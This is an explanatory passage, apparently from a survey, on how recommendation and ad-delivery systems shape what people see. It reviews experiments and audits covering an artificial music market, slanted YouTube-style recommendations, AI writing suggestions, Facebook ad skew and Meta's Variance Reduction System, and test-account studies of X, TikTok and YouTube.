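Effort depends on how far a student would have to climb within their own group. For example, studying ten hours a week might move a student from the 40th to the 70th percentile in one group, but from the 40th to the 90th in another where few people study that much. The same change then requires more effort from the second student, so the two may copy different people.

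After one round of copying, segregation between male and female students could rise or fall, depending on the prediction model. Heidari and colleagues then added a fairness constraint to a linear model. A weak constraint reduced clustering, but a strong one left the students more clustered than before. The constraint gives better predictions to some members of the disadvantaged group, who then have less reason to change. But they also become role models for the rest of the group, and only a simulation on the particular data can show which effect is stronger.

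The result relies on the assumption that people find it hard to imitate someone whose characteristics are rare in their own group. The simulation also ends after one round and never retrains the prediction model, so it covers only half of a feedback loop.

Real people may respond in ways that a model leaves out. Matias and Wright (2022), in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, describe how Instagram restricted harmful searches in 2012 to protect users from content about self-harm and eating disorders. The people promoting this content adapted and became more popular. Matias and Wright conclude that nobody can yet reliably predict how adaptive algorithms and human behaviour will interact.

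### A music market with eight histories

In experiments with real participants, researchers don't have to assume a rule for how people behave. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a music website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a site popular with teenagers and young adults. Participants chose which songs to listen to, rated each one they heard from one to five stars and then decided whether to download it.

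The researchers ran two experiments, with 7,149 participants in the first and 7,192 in the second. In each, they randomly assigned 20% of participants to an independent condition, where people saw only the names of the bands and songs. They assigned another 10% to each of eight "worlds", where people also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

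Each of the eight worlds was like one run of the urn, but with real listeners. Because a choice in one world could not affect the counts in another, the design avoided much of the interference that distorts A/B tests. However, the design requires thousands of participants to produce only eight histories.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its market share, which is its downloads divided by all downloads in that world. They calculated inequality with the same Gini index that Lazovich and colleagues used for authors on Twitter, but applied it to the songs' market shares. They defined the unpredictability of a song as the average difference in its market share between two worlds:

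u_i = (Σ |m_i,j − m_i,k|) / number of pairs of worlds

where m_i,j is the share of song i in world j and the sum covers each of the 28 pairs of worlds once. If a song had 10%, 4% and 1% of the market in three worlds, the differences would be 6, 9 and 3 percentage points, so its unpredictability would be 6 points. Overall unpredictability is the average across all the songs. For the two-song urn, it would be 0 with independent listeners, 1/3 with proportional reinforcement and 1/2 with a single winner. The figure is much lower with 48 songs, because the average song has only about 2% of the market.

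Two worlds would differ somewhat even if nobody looked at the download counts. In the first experiment, each world had about 830 downloads, or 17 per song, so chance alone could noticeably change a song's share. To measure this effect, the researchers randomly split the independent participants into two halves, each about the size of one world, and compared them. They repeated this 1,000 times and used the average difference as their baseline.

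In both experiments, songs' success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent condition, and it was less predictable across the worlds than in the baseline. These differences were statistically significant. The songs that did best in the independent condition seldom did badly in the worlds, and the ones that did worst seldom became hits, but songs in between could have almost any level of success.

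Worlds with the same songs, the same starting point and interchangeable audiences produced different hits, which Salganik and colleagues call inherent unpredictability. Better market research could not remove this uncertainty, because it came from the order in which people arrived and what they happened to choose. In hindsight, each world's chart would look like a simple record of its listeners' tastes.

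Inequality and unpredictability were both higher in the second experiment, which changed the layout and order of the songs. The first experiment showed them in a three-column grid, in a random order for each participant. The second used a single column and, in the eight worlds, sorted it by downloads. People tend to look at the top of a list even if they don't care what others chose, so the stronger effect could come from the songs' positions as well as from a wish to follow others' choices.

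The participants changed too, because the researchers recruited from different parts of the youth website. In the first experiment 36% were female, compared with 74% in the second. Salganik and colleagues doubt that this had a substantial effect. Random assignment makes the comparisons within each experiment valid, but the increase between experiments has several possible causes.

The researchers expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and media attention. Their participants also chose from few songs and could not share opinions on the site. Their expectation is plausible, but real listeners have months to tire of a bad hit and discover something better, which could weaken the effect of early luck.

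### Songs with false popularity

*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) describes a later experiment, with 12,207 participants, that tested whether false popularity could become real. The researchers inverted the popularity shown to new participants, so that unpopular songs looked like hits and vice versa. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs eventually recovered, but overall the link between a song's appeal and its popularity weakened.

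The urn helps explain how both results are possible. Suppose a good song has twice the appeal of a bad one, but the chart falsely shows 10 plays for the good song and 90 for the bad one. If reinforcement is proportional to plays, the good song gets the next play with probability 2 × 10 / (2 × 10 + 90) = 18%. This is higher than its 10% share, so it tends to catch up. If reinforcement is proportional to the square of plays, the probability is 2 × 100 / (2 × 100 + 8,100) = 2.4%, so it tends to fall further behind. A song's recovery therefore depends on both how much better it is and how strongly people follow the chart.

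Participants also downloaded fewer songs overall when the popularity information was false. A company running such a chart might notice the drop in its usual metrics, but total downloads would not show which songs had lost their audience.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

The music experiments measured what people chose, but a recommender could change what people watch without changing what they believe. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested for both effects in four studies with 8,883 people, using a video website that looked like YouTube. The team included Chaney and Stewart, who had worked on the homogenisation simulation.

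In the first three studies, participants watched a starting video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more. After each video they saw four recommendations, which the researchers had taken from YouTube's own and rebalanced. Two of the four were on the same political side as the last video in the balanced version, and three were in the slanted version. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and immediately after it. They spent an average of 23 minutes on the site.

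Liberals shown the slanted version chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals shown the balanced version, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. The researchers measured opinions with an index of the policy questions, from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They had enough participants to detect shifts of about 0.02 to 0.04, but most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. In the third study, however, slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

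This was a mild filter bubble. The recommendations were based on the last video watched rather than on the person, so anyone who picked the one opposing video was then offered three more from that side. Someone who started with a liberal video and chose at random would pick a liberal video with a probability of 0.75 at the first choice, 0.63 at the second (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), 0.56 at the third and 0.53 at the fourth. The average is 0.62, compared with 0.50 in the balanced version. Over four choices, the difference is about half a video per person, so it is not surprising that opinions hardly changed.

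The fourth study used a stronger treatment to test the idea of a "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. Its 1,032 participants watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increasing extremity had no detectable effect on opinions. Moderates did shift modestly depending on which side's videos they saw, so the index could detect persuasion.

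Liu and colleagues cannot rule out effects that build up over months or years, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. The recommendations in their studies also did not depend on what participants had watched before the session. Participants' choices did not retrain the recommender or give video makers a reason to change what they produced, so the studies left out most of the feedback loop.

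### Writing with AI suggestions

A writing assistant can make people more alike without showing them play counts, because everyone gets suggestions from the same model. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English. Participants wrote about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose some participants to get autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

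The researchers used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then calculated how similar the lists were on a scale from −1 to 1. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing towards unaided Indian writing by 0.12.

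Part of this difference may come from how much each group used the tool. Suggestions supplied about 53% of the text in Indian participants' essays and 42% in Americans', so they could change the Indian participants' writing more.

The model's suggestions had a clear Western slant. The first food it suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. People often ignored these suggestions and wrote about what they had in mind. Almost the same proportion of Indians chose Christmas with suggestions (five of 36) as without them (three of 24). The suggestions changed how participants described a topic more than which topic they chose. In an unaided essay about Diwali, one participant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, while an assisted essay on the same festival mentioned family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth".

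Even the emails, which had little to do with food or festivals, became harder to tell apart by country. A classifier identified the writer's country for 83% of emails written without suggestions and 60% of those written with them. Always guessing "India" would have been right for 55% of the assisted emails. Grammar correction does not seem to explain the change, since errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

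The similarity result is less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests, because the statistical test treated every pair of texts as a separate observation. The 2,784 pairs of texts written without suggestions came from only 53 people, so one unusual writer could affect about a hundred pairs.

In a preliminary check, the model switched to Indian suggestions once the text had an Indian context. An assistant that waited for a few more words before making its first suggestion might therefore influence Indian writers less towards Western subjects, though the researchers did not test this.

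## Paired advertisements that reveal divided audiences

In an artificial market, researchers decide how the rankings work. Outsiders can also test a real platform's rankings, without its cooperation, by buying adverts. Platforms tell advertisers the age, gender and location of the people who saw each advert, so a researcher can run two adverts at the same time and compare their audiences.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 running hundreds of Facebook adverts for *Discrimination through optimization* (2019). They requested the same audience for an advert for country albums and an advert for hip-hop albums, but Facebook showed the first mainly to white users and the second mainly to Black users. This is the clearest measured case of a learned ranking system showing different culture to different groups.

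### How the auction chooses an audience

An advertiser on Facebook supplies the advert, chooses who is eligible to see it and sets a budget. Facebook then decides which of the eligible people actually see it. Each time there is space for an advert on someone's screen, Facebook runs an auction among the adverts that could fill it. The winner is the advert with the highest "total value", and Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula as

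total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The quality score rates the advert's text and images. Advertisers usually set only a budget and let Facebook bid for them, so Facebook's models control the bid as well as the other two quantities, and the advertiser sees none of the three.

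Suppose a shop bids $1 per click on an advert for country albums. The model predicts that 2% of one group would click on it and 1.6% of another, so if we ignore quality, the advert's total value is 2 cents for the first group and 1.6 cents for the second. If a rival advert is worth 1.8 cents for everyone, the albums advert wins every auction for the first group and none for the second, even though the second group's predicted click rate is four-fifths of the first's. Real rivals vary from one auction to the next, which makes the division less extreme, but a modest difference in predicted interest can still become a large difference in exposure.

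### Changing only the advert

Ali and colleagues ran each set of adverts at the same time, targeting the same people with the same budget. The adverts therefore faced the same competition from other advertisers, so any difference between their audiences had to come from their content.

The budgets had to match because budget alone can change an advert's audience. When the researchers ran one advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50, its audience went from over 55% men at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest. This is probably because other advertisers compete harder for women, so an advert with a small budget loses more of the auctions to reach them.

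Facebook reported the gender of an advert's audience but not the race, so the researchers inferred race from location. Voter records in North Carolina are public and include each person's race. Facebook lets advertisers upload lists of people, which it matches to accounts. It also reports viewers' locations by media market, a group of counties that receive similar television and radio stations. For the music adverts, the researchers uploaded 900,002 white voters from the Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham markets and 892,097 Black voters from four other markets, including Charlotte and Greensboro. If Facebook reported a viewer in Raleigh–Durham, that person was probably white.

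About 10% of deliveries went to people outside all these markets, who may have been travelling or have moved, so the researchers could not assign them a race. This share was similar across the advertisements.

The three music adverts linked to lists of the previous year's best albums. The audience was 45% white for a general top 30, 80% white for country and 13% white for hip-hop. The unassigned deliveries could not explain this gap. Even if they had all gone to Black users for the country advert and to white users for the hip-hop advert, the country audience would still have been 72% white and the hip-hop audience 22% white.

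The joint exposure index is another way to measure the division. If the country and hip-hop adverts each reached 1,000 different people, the joint exposure of white users to Black users would be (800/930) × (200/1,000) + (130/930) × (870/1,000) = 0.29. If both adverts reached the same mix of people, it would be 0.535.

The general advert's 45% is a better baseline than the 50% expected from the voter lists, because Facebook may have matched more Black voters than white voters to accounts, or the two groups may have used the site at different times. Ali and colleagues therefore treat only differences between adverts as evidence of skew.

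The music test has another weakness. All the white voters on the list came from one set of markets and all the Black voters from the other, so if people in Raleigh liked country more than people in Charlotte did, the regional difference would look like a racial one. Regional differences in taste would have to be very large to account for the whole gap, but they could account for part of it.

### Images that nobody could see

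Ali and colleagues investigated whether Facebook shows every advert evenly at first and then favours the groups that click on it. They ran adverts for bodybuilding, which reached an audience of over 75% men, and for cosmetics, which reached an audience of over 90% women. The image caused most of the difference. When the adverts had only a link and a blank picture, men made up 48% of the bodybuilding advert's audience and 40% of the cosmetics advert's.

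The audiences were divided from the start of each run. When the researchers swapped the two images after about six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, although neither gender's click rate had changed significantly.

A further test removed any influence from people's reactions to the images. The researchers took five pictures that would stereotypically interest men and five that would interest women, and made copies that were 98% transparent. Facebook displayed the copies as white squares, but the files still contained the image data. Every advert had the same text and link.

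Adverts with the masculine pictures reached an audience that was 43% men, compared with 39% for the feminine ones. When the researchers opened the adverts to all adult users in the United States, the figures were 58% and 44%. The gender split for the invisible pictures was statistically indistinguishable from that for the visible ones.

People could not have reacted differently to identical white squares, so Facebook's software must have read the files and used what it found to choose an audience. The test doesn't show how the software did this. It may have matched each file to earlier adverts that men had clicked on more often, without having a category for "masculine" pictures.

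### Jobs and homes

Ali and colleagues then advertised eleven types of job, from doctor to taxi driver, with links to real vacancies. The ad for each job had five versions with different pictures. Four showed a Black or white man or woman, and one showed nobody. All the ads ran for 24 hours with the same target audience and budget.

The audience for the lumber adverts was over 90% men and over 70% white, while the audience for the janitor adverts was over 65% women and over 75% Black. The audience was 85% women for supermarket cashier adverts and 75% Black for taxi driver adverts. Eleven jobs make 55 possible pairs, some of which would probably differ by chance, but most of the differences remained significant after the researchers corrected for this.

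The job adverts used the same voter list as the music adverts, so regional differences could again have affected the racial figures. For the housing adverts, the researchers used two lists. In the first, the white voters came from the Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham markets and the Black voters from the other four, and the second reversed this. If people in Charlotte were keener on luxury flats, the Black share of the audience would rise with the first list and the white share with the second, so the effect would largely cancel out.

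The estimated white share of the audience still ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale. The audiences differed little by gender. These results come from a small set of adverts written by researchers, and Ali and colleagues do not claim that every lumber or housing advert reaches a similar audience.

### The relevance defence

Ali and colleagues concede that if Black and white people's musical preferences differ substantially, the music result could be relevance "working as intended". *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) also cites an economic argument for this from Baumann and colleagues, who found that when groups engage with an advert at different rates, equal delivery makes the system perform worse, even if its predictions are perfect.

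The experiment did not measure what anyone listened to, so it cannot show how much of the division came from users' tastes and how much from the system's steering. But as the auction example shows, the difference in exposure could be much larger than the difference in taste. The system may also be slow to correct its mistakes, because a Black user who would have clicked on the country advert but isn't shown it can't click, and that interest never enters the training data. Anyone can tune in to a country station, but a Facebook user has no easy way to find out which adverts other people are getting.

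The defence is weaker for jobs and homes, because American law prohibits discrimination in marketing them. A platform could still argue that its audience for a job reflects who is qualified. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) therefore controlled for qualifications. Suppose two firms want drivers with the same licence and experience, but one firm's drivers are mostly men and the other's mostly women. If the first firm's advert reaches more men than the second's, qualifications cannot be the reason. The paper found gender differences on Facebook beyond what qualifications could justify, but none on LinkedIn. This suggests that the skew is avoidable, though the two sites also have different users and advertisers.

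The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has ruled that Meta, Facebook's parent company, discriminated by gender in showing job adverts, according to *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 Anadolu Ajansı interview with Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann. Bannor described tests in which the campaign group Global Witness paid to run adverts for real vacancies on Facebook, with gender-neutral wording and pictures.

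### The settlement and the Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that its housing adverts broke the Fair Housing Act, partly because its delivery algorithms relied on protected characteristics such as race and sex. The court approved a settlement six days later, according to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act. It also agreed not to offer housing advertisers targeting options that directly describe protected characteristics, and to build a system to reduce disparities in delivery. In January 2023 the two sides agreed on numerical targets, with court oversight until 27 June 2026, as the Justice Department announced.

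The settlement required a definition of disparity. Its baseline is the eligible audience, which consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any advert on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the advert views by those people in that period. Its delivery ratio is its share of the views of this particular advert. The disparity, which the settlement calls variance, is

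variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio of group − delivery ratio of group|

The variance is the share of views that would have to move between groups to match the baseline. If we treat the general albums advert as the baseline and assume that views split the same way as people, the country advert has a variance of ½ × (|0.45 − 0.80| + |0.55 − 0.20|) = 0.35, or 35%. The settlement's thresholds are 10% and 5%.

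Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) repeatedly measures an advert's variance while the advert runs. A model then raises or lowers the bid for particular viewers, based on the latest variance and a numerical summary of each viewer. The model does not receive the viewer's race or gender, so it can reduce variance only because the summary correlates with them. Meta measures variance using people's self-reported gender and an estimate of their race from surname and postcode. The system covers adverts for housing, employment and credit, so it would not have affected those for the albums.

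Meta had to keep variance below the thresholds for an agreed percentage of housing adverts, known as coverage. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for May to August 2024:

| Variance | Target, adverts with 300 or more views | Result | Target, adverts with over 1,000 views | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
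| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. Its margins for race had been narrower in late 2023, when Guidehouse reported coverage of 81.3% and 58.8% for adverts with at least 300 views. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) had already described an earlier verification as another step towards fairness in its adverts.

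Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and pays with the government's consent, recalculated these percentages and got exactly the same figures as Meta. But Meta supplied the totals for each advert, so the agreement confirms Meta's arithmetic more than its data. Guidehouse had no records of individual users, so it tested Meta's procedures on artificial data. It found that the results were sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone a race, though it considered Meta's 50% threshold reasonable.

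### Equal shares of a smaller audience

The targets allow several ways to reduce variance without giving more people access to housing adverts. Imana, Shen and colleagues point out that the settlement's measure is based on views rather than the number of people reached. If an advert reaches 100 men once each and one woman 100 times, each gender gets half the views, which would count as perfectly equal if the baseline were even.

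Coverage also gives every advert the same weight, however many people see it. In a study of about 33,000 political adverts, Imana and colleagues found that a platform that met the 10% threshold for race on 81% of adverts but left out the most-viewed 19% would exempt 79% of all views. They present this as a loophole and do not show that Meta used it.

Another problem is levelling down, in which a system achieves equality by reducing what the better-off group gets. Suppose an advert reaches 600 women and 400 men, and the baseline is an even split. Showing it to 200 fewer women would cut the variance from 10% to zero without reaching any more men. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) also warns that Meta could meet its targets this way.

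Ali and colleagues could rely on percentages because they only wanted to detect a difference between adverts. But a company that must meet a percentage target can do so by showing the advert to fewer people, so the target also needs a minimum audience size. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring variance by people reached, setting separate targets for large and small campaigns, and not letting the system reduce an advert's total views.

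The researchers tested Meta's system with 36 pairs of adverts, running each advert once with the VRS and once without. Advertisers must declare housing adverts, and doing so switches on the VRS, so the researchers used adverts for other things, including a hair product and golf, and declared one copy of each to be about housing. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. The two copies went to different random samples of voters so that they would not bid against each other.

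The system reduced racial variance from above 10% in all 18 tests of race to below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. Even without the system, gender variance was below 5% in 15 of 18 tests.

The exact racial figures should be read with some caution because outsiders cannot see Meta's baseline. Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the audiences of the adverts that ran with the VRS, so those audiences were bound to be fairly close to the estimate on average. If the VRS had pushed every advert towards the wrong mix, their test would not have revealed it. The test does show that adverts for very different products reached much more similar audiences with the VRS on.

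With the system on, the average advert also reached 9.8% fewer people, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. The hair advert would otherwise have gone disproportionately to Black women. In four of its six tests, fewer people in both of the groups compared saw it, so levelling down did occur, at least in these small campaigns.

Meta had extended the system to employment and credit voluntarily, without published targets. When the researchers declared the hair advert to be about housing, 43–44% of its audience was Black. When they declared it to be about jobs or credit, the figure was 55–60%, not far below the 60–65% without the system. This comparison used only one advert, but it suggests that the system's constraint was much weaker where no court enforced a target.

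### Splitting the budget

Equality did not require this loss of reach. Imana and colleagues also divided a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of tests, this reached more people in each group than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person. Housing advertisers cannot easily do this themselves. By 2019, as Ali and colleagues note, Facebook had settled earlier lawsuits by ending gender targeting for housing adverts and blocking other options that appeared to relate to protected groups. Meta could split the budget for them, using the estimates of race and gender it already makes.

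Corpus and Koenecke adapted the method for an American state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search. Women were underrepresented among the state's business owners, and the agency wanted its adverts to reach men and women equally. From April to November 2024, Google consistently showed the adverts to more people it had labelled male than female.

Splitting the budget between men and women would have excluded everyone whose gender Google had not inferred, since Google offers no way to target those people directly. They are more likely to be non-binary, or to be poor, because poorer people tend to use the internet less and so leave less data. Corpus and Koenecke therefore designed a split that included them and ran it in January and February 2025. The split reduced the skew compared with no targeting, and cost less than targeting every group separately. Because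 Google reports no gender for the people it has not labelled, nobody can check how evenly the adverts reached men and women among them.

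## Audits with test accounts and crawlers

Researchers can learn what a platform shows a particular kind of person by creating an account for an imaginary person of that kind and recording its feed. The idea comes from studies of housing discrimination that economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s. In a common version for hiring, researchers send employers CVs that differ only in a name suggesting the applicant's race, then compare the replies.

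Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed adapting this method to online platforms and described five designs:

- In a code audit, researchers read the program, although its behaviour may depend on data they don't have.
- In a user survey, they ask people what they saw or collect records of their normal use, which makes causes hard to establish.
- In a scraping audit, a program sends the platform many requests and saves the results, without acting like an ordinary user.
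- In a test-account audit, programs pose as users, so researchers can control how the users differ.
- In a crowdsourced audit, researchers recruit people to do what the test accounts would have done.

Sandvig and colleagues thought crowdsourcing was the most promising audit design, largely because American computer-crime law seemed to make automated designs risky. They found it absurd that the law appeared to let researchers hire people to do what a program could do, but not use a program that posed as a person. Many researchers have used programs anyway, because they cost less than hiring people and are easier to control.

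### A crawl of three film sites

*A Network-centric Framework for Auditing Recommendation Systems* (Dash, Mukherjee and Ghosh, 2019) compared the film database IMDb, the film shop on Google Play and Netflix's DVD rental site, which all recommended other films on each film's page. A crawler started from one film, saved its recommendations, opened the pages of those films and continued until it found no new films. In about two weeks, it collected 172,582 films from IMDb, 24,016 from Netflix and 2,143 from Google Play.

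The researchers treated each site's recommendations as a directed network, with an arrow from each film to every film recommended on its page. They simulated users who each took 400 steps through the network. At every step, a user either chose one of the current film's recommendations at random or jumped to a random film in the catalogue. The probability of jumping ranged from 0, for users who always followed recommendations, to 1, for users who always ignored them. Eleven probabilities and ten popular starting films gave 110 groups, each with ten users.

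Dash and colleagues measured segregation with two of the indices from Chakraborty and colleagues, evenness and concentration. Evenness here is high when a group spreads its viewing evenly across genres. It was 11% higher on IMDb than on Google Play and nearly 4% higher on IMDb than on Netflix, so by this measure IMDb segregated its users least and Google Play most. Concentration hardly differed between the sites.

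Comparing users within one site gives better evidence about its recommendations than comparing sites. Users who always jump ignore the recommendations, so their evenness depends only on the catalogue and its genre labels. Following recommendations made little difference on IMDb, but on Google Play, users who always followed them had 8% lower evenness than the others. Because only these users showed the drop, much of the gap between the two sites probably comes from their catalogues or from their different numbers of genres (29 on IMDb and 15 on Google Play).

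The ranking of the sites also depends on the measure. The assortativity coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, is high when the recommendations for a film are mostly of the same genre as the film. It was 0.07 for Netflix, 0.15 for IMDb and 0.40 for Google Play, so Netflix's recommendations were the most mixed by genre at a single step. Neither measure compares what different groups saw. If every group watched only action films, evenness would be close to zero even though they all saw the same kind of film.

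The crawl's most important omission was personalisation. Dash and colleagues ran it from a single internet address, without logging in or storing any history, so that the sites could not tailor their pages. This made the comparison fairer, but it meant that all the simulated users on a site moved through the same network. On a real site, two people who open the same film's page may get different recommendations because of what they watched before. The simulated users also chose at random, whereas real people pick films they expect to like.

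### How a test-account audit works

Test accounts let an audit include personalisation. Researchers first build profiles, each with an age, a location and a language. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, ran its accounts on computers physically in the country and used each account only once, so that one test could not affect the next.

Researchers then give each account a history. For *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers created 25 accounts posing as people aged 22 to 25 and trained them on paired left-leaning and right-leaning channels, such as CNN and Fox News. They checked whether each account's first recommendations reflected its intended politics, retrained the accounts that failed and excluded any that failed again. Keeping those accounts could have hidden a real effect, but excluding them means the results apply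 only to users whose recommendations reflect their politics.

Auditors then script how each account behaves. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) had each account scroll through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. In one test, the account watched most videos once, but those with chosen hashtags, such as "cooking" or "puppy", for four times their length. A control account running at the same time watched every video once. The program recorded each video's description, hashtags and view count.

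Finally, the researchers compare the feeds, allowing for noise. When Mosnar and colleagues ran two accounts with the same settings and behaviour, the hashtags in their feeds were only 10% similar on average. Suppose an account in another country is 4% similar to an American control. Location explains at most 6 percentage points of the 96% difference, because identical accounts already differ by 90% on average. Even that is uncertain with a single pair, since similarity between identical control accounts ranged from 2% to 28%. An audit therefore needs several copies of each profile to distinguish a small effect from chance.

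### Political recommendations on X

A chronological feed offers no baseline for posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow, so *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2025) built one from test accounts. The study ran 120 of them on X from 2 October to 19 November 2024, around the American presidential election, and collected 9.79 million posts.

Thirty accounts followed ten left-leaning news outlets and four Democratic accounts, including Kamala Harris's. Thirty followed their right-leaning and Republican counterparts. Another thirty, the balanced accounts, followed both candidates and outlets from both sides, and the last thirty followed nobody. None of the accounts clicked on or liked a post.

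For each author whom an account did not follow, the researchers counted appearances per 1,000 posts, giving more weight to posts near the top of the feed. They then compared partisan accounts with balanced ones:

amplification = ((appearances in partisan feeds + 1) / (appearances in balanced feeds + 1) − 1) × 100%

If an author appears three times per 1,000 posts in left-leaning feeds and once in balanced feeds, amplification is (3 + 1)/(1 + 1) − 1 = 100%, although the author appears three times as often. Adding 1 to each rate prevents rare authors from producing very large ratios, but it makes differences look smaller.

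Left-leaning and right-leaning feeds both showed more of the authors who shared their politics and less of their opponents. Among the 50 authors recommended most to each side, those who were amplified gained an average of 37% in left-leaning feeds and 30% in right-leaning feeds. Following a few partisan accounts was enough to produce this effect, without any clicks.

The accounts that followed nobody saw more from right-leaning authors than from left-leaning ones. Among the 20 authors they saw most, right-leaning authors had 30% of the exposure and left-leaning authors 13%. Among the top 100, the figures were 31% and 21%. There is no baseline of what was available on X to compare these figures with. If right-leaning posts were more popular with users in those weeks, a feed that ranked posts by popularity would have produced a similar gap. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that trending topics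 and the interests X makes new users select could have affected the result.

### Adverts for teenagers on TikTok

The European Union bans platforms from using profiling to target adverts at minors, but the ban covers only adverts that someone pays the platform to show. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, tested whether minors were still shown other commercial videos, such as influencers' paid endorsements, that matched their interests.

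The researchers created pairs of accounts with the same interest, gender and location (Germany). One account in each pair was 16 or 17 years old and the other 20 or 21. After a day of training, each account used TikTok for an hour a day for ten days in December 2025, liking and saving every video that matched its interest. The researchers ran four pairs but dropped the politics pair because their model had trouble labelling its videos. The remaining six accounts saw 7,095 videos, and the model classified 1,346 of them as adverts. It identified the type of advert correctly in about 90% of the videos the researchers checked by hand.

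The profiling effect is the share of an account's adverts that matched its interest, minus the share on that topic among adverts shown to accounts of the same age group with other interests. For example, 136 of the 148 influencer and brand adverts shown to the minor interested in beauty were about beauty (92%), compared with 5 of the 89 shown to the other two minors (6%), so the profiling effect was 86 percentage points. The table gives the effect for each account, with the number of adverts in brackets.

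| Account | Adverts paid for through TikTok | Influencer and brand adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | −24 points (21) | +86 points (148) |
| Beauty, adult | +16 points (6) | +60 points (240) |
| Fitness, minor | No adverts | +84 points (45) |
| Fitness, adult | +10 points (301) | +67 points (233) |
| Gaming, minor | +33 points (7) | +93 points (44) |
| Gaming, adult | +14 points (208) | +87 points (93) |

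Only 14 of the 237 influencer and brand adverts shown to minors had the label that TikTok requires. Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complied with the ban on profiling in formal adverts, but that profiling continued in adverts outside the legal definition.

The first part of this conclusion rests on 28 paid adverts, which are too few to rule out profiling. The evidence that TikTok showed minors fewer paid adverts is much stronger, since the three adults saw 515. The second part is convincing as a description of what the minors saw, but it doesn't show that TikTok targeted adverts at them any differently from other videos. Influencers' adverts appear in the feed as ordinary videos, so a recommender that ignored whether a video was commercial would also match these adverts to users' interests. A real teenager with several interests would probably see a weaker match than these accounts,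 which each had one.

### Counterfactual bots

None of these audits can show what people would have watched without recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by giving test accounts the viewing histories of real people. The researchers selected 125 histories from a panel of 87,988 American desktop users, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos, who are rare.

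For each history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about each bot's preferences. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. The other three followed recommendations: one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked randomly from the sidebar and one picked randomly from the homepage. The researchers repeated most of the tests, for a total of 1,304 runs.

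They defined the user's preference as

preference = partisanship of the real user's videos − partisanship of the recommendation-following bot's videos

Suppose the real user's videos average 0.6 on a partisanship scale from 0 to 1, and the bot's average 0.4. An ordinary test-account audit would measure only the bot's 0.4 and might conclude that YouTube promotes partisan videos. Comparing the two averages shows that this user would have watched videos that were less partisan on average by relying on the recommendations.

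This is broadly what Hosseinmardi and colleagues found. The difference was small for people who watched centrist videos and larger for more partisan users. A separate test on heavy viewers of far-left videos gave similar results.

In a second experiment, bots with far-right histories switched to watching what a centrist user had watched. Far-right videos disappeared from their sidebar recommendations after roughly 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage even after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar.

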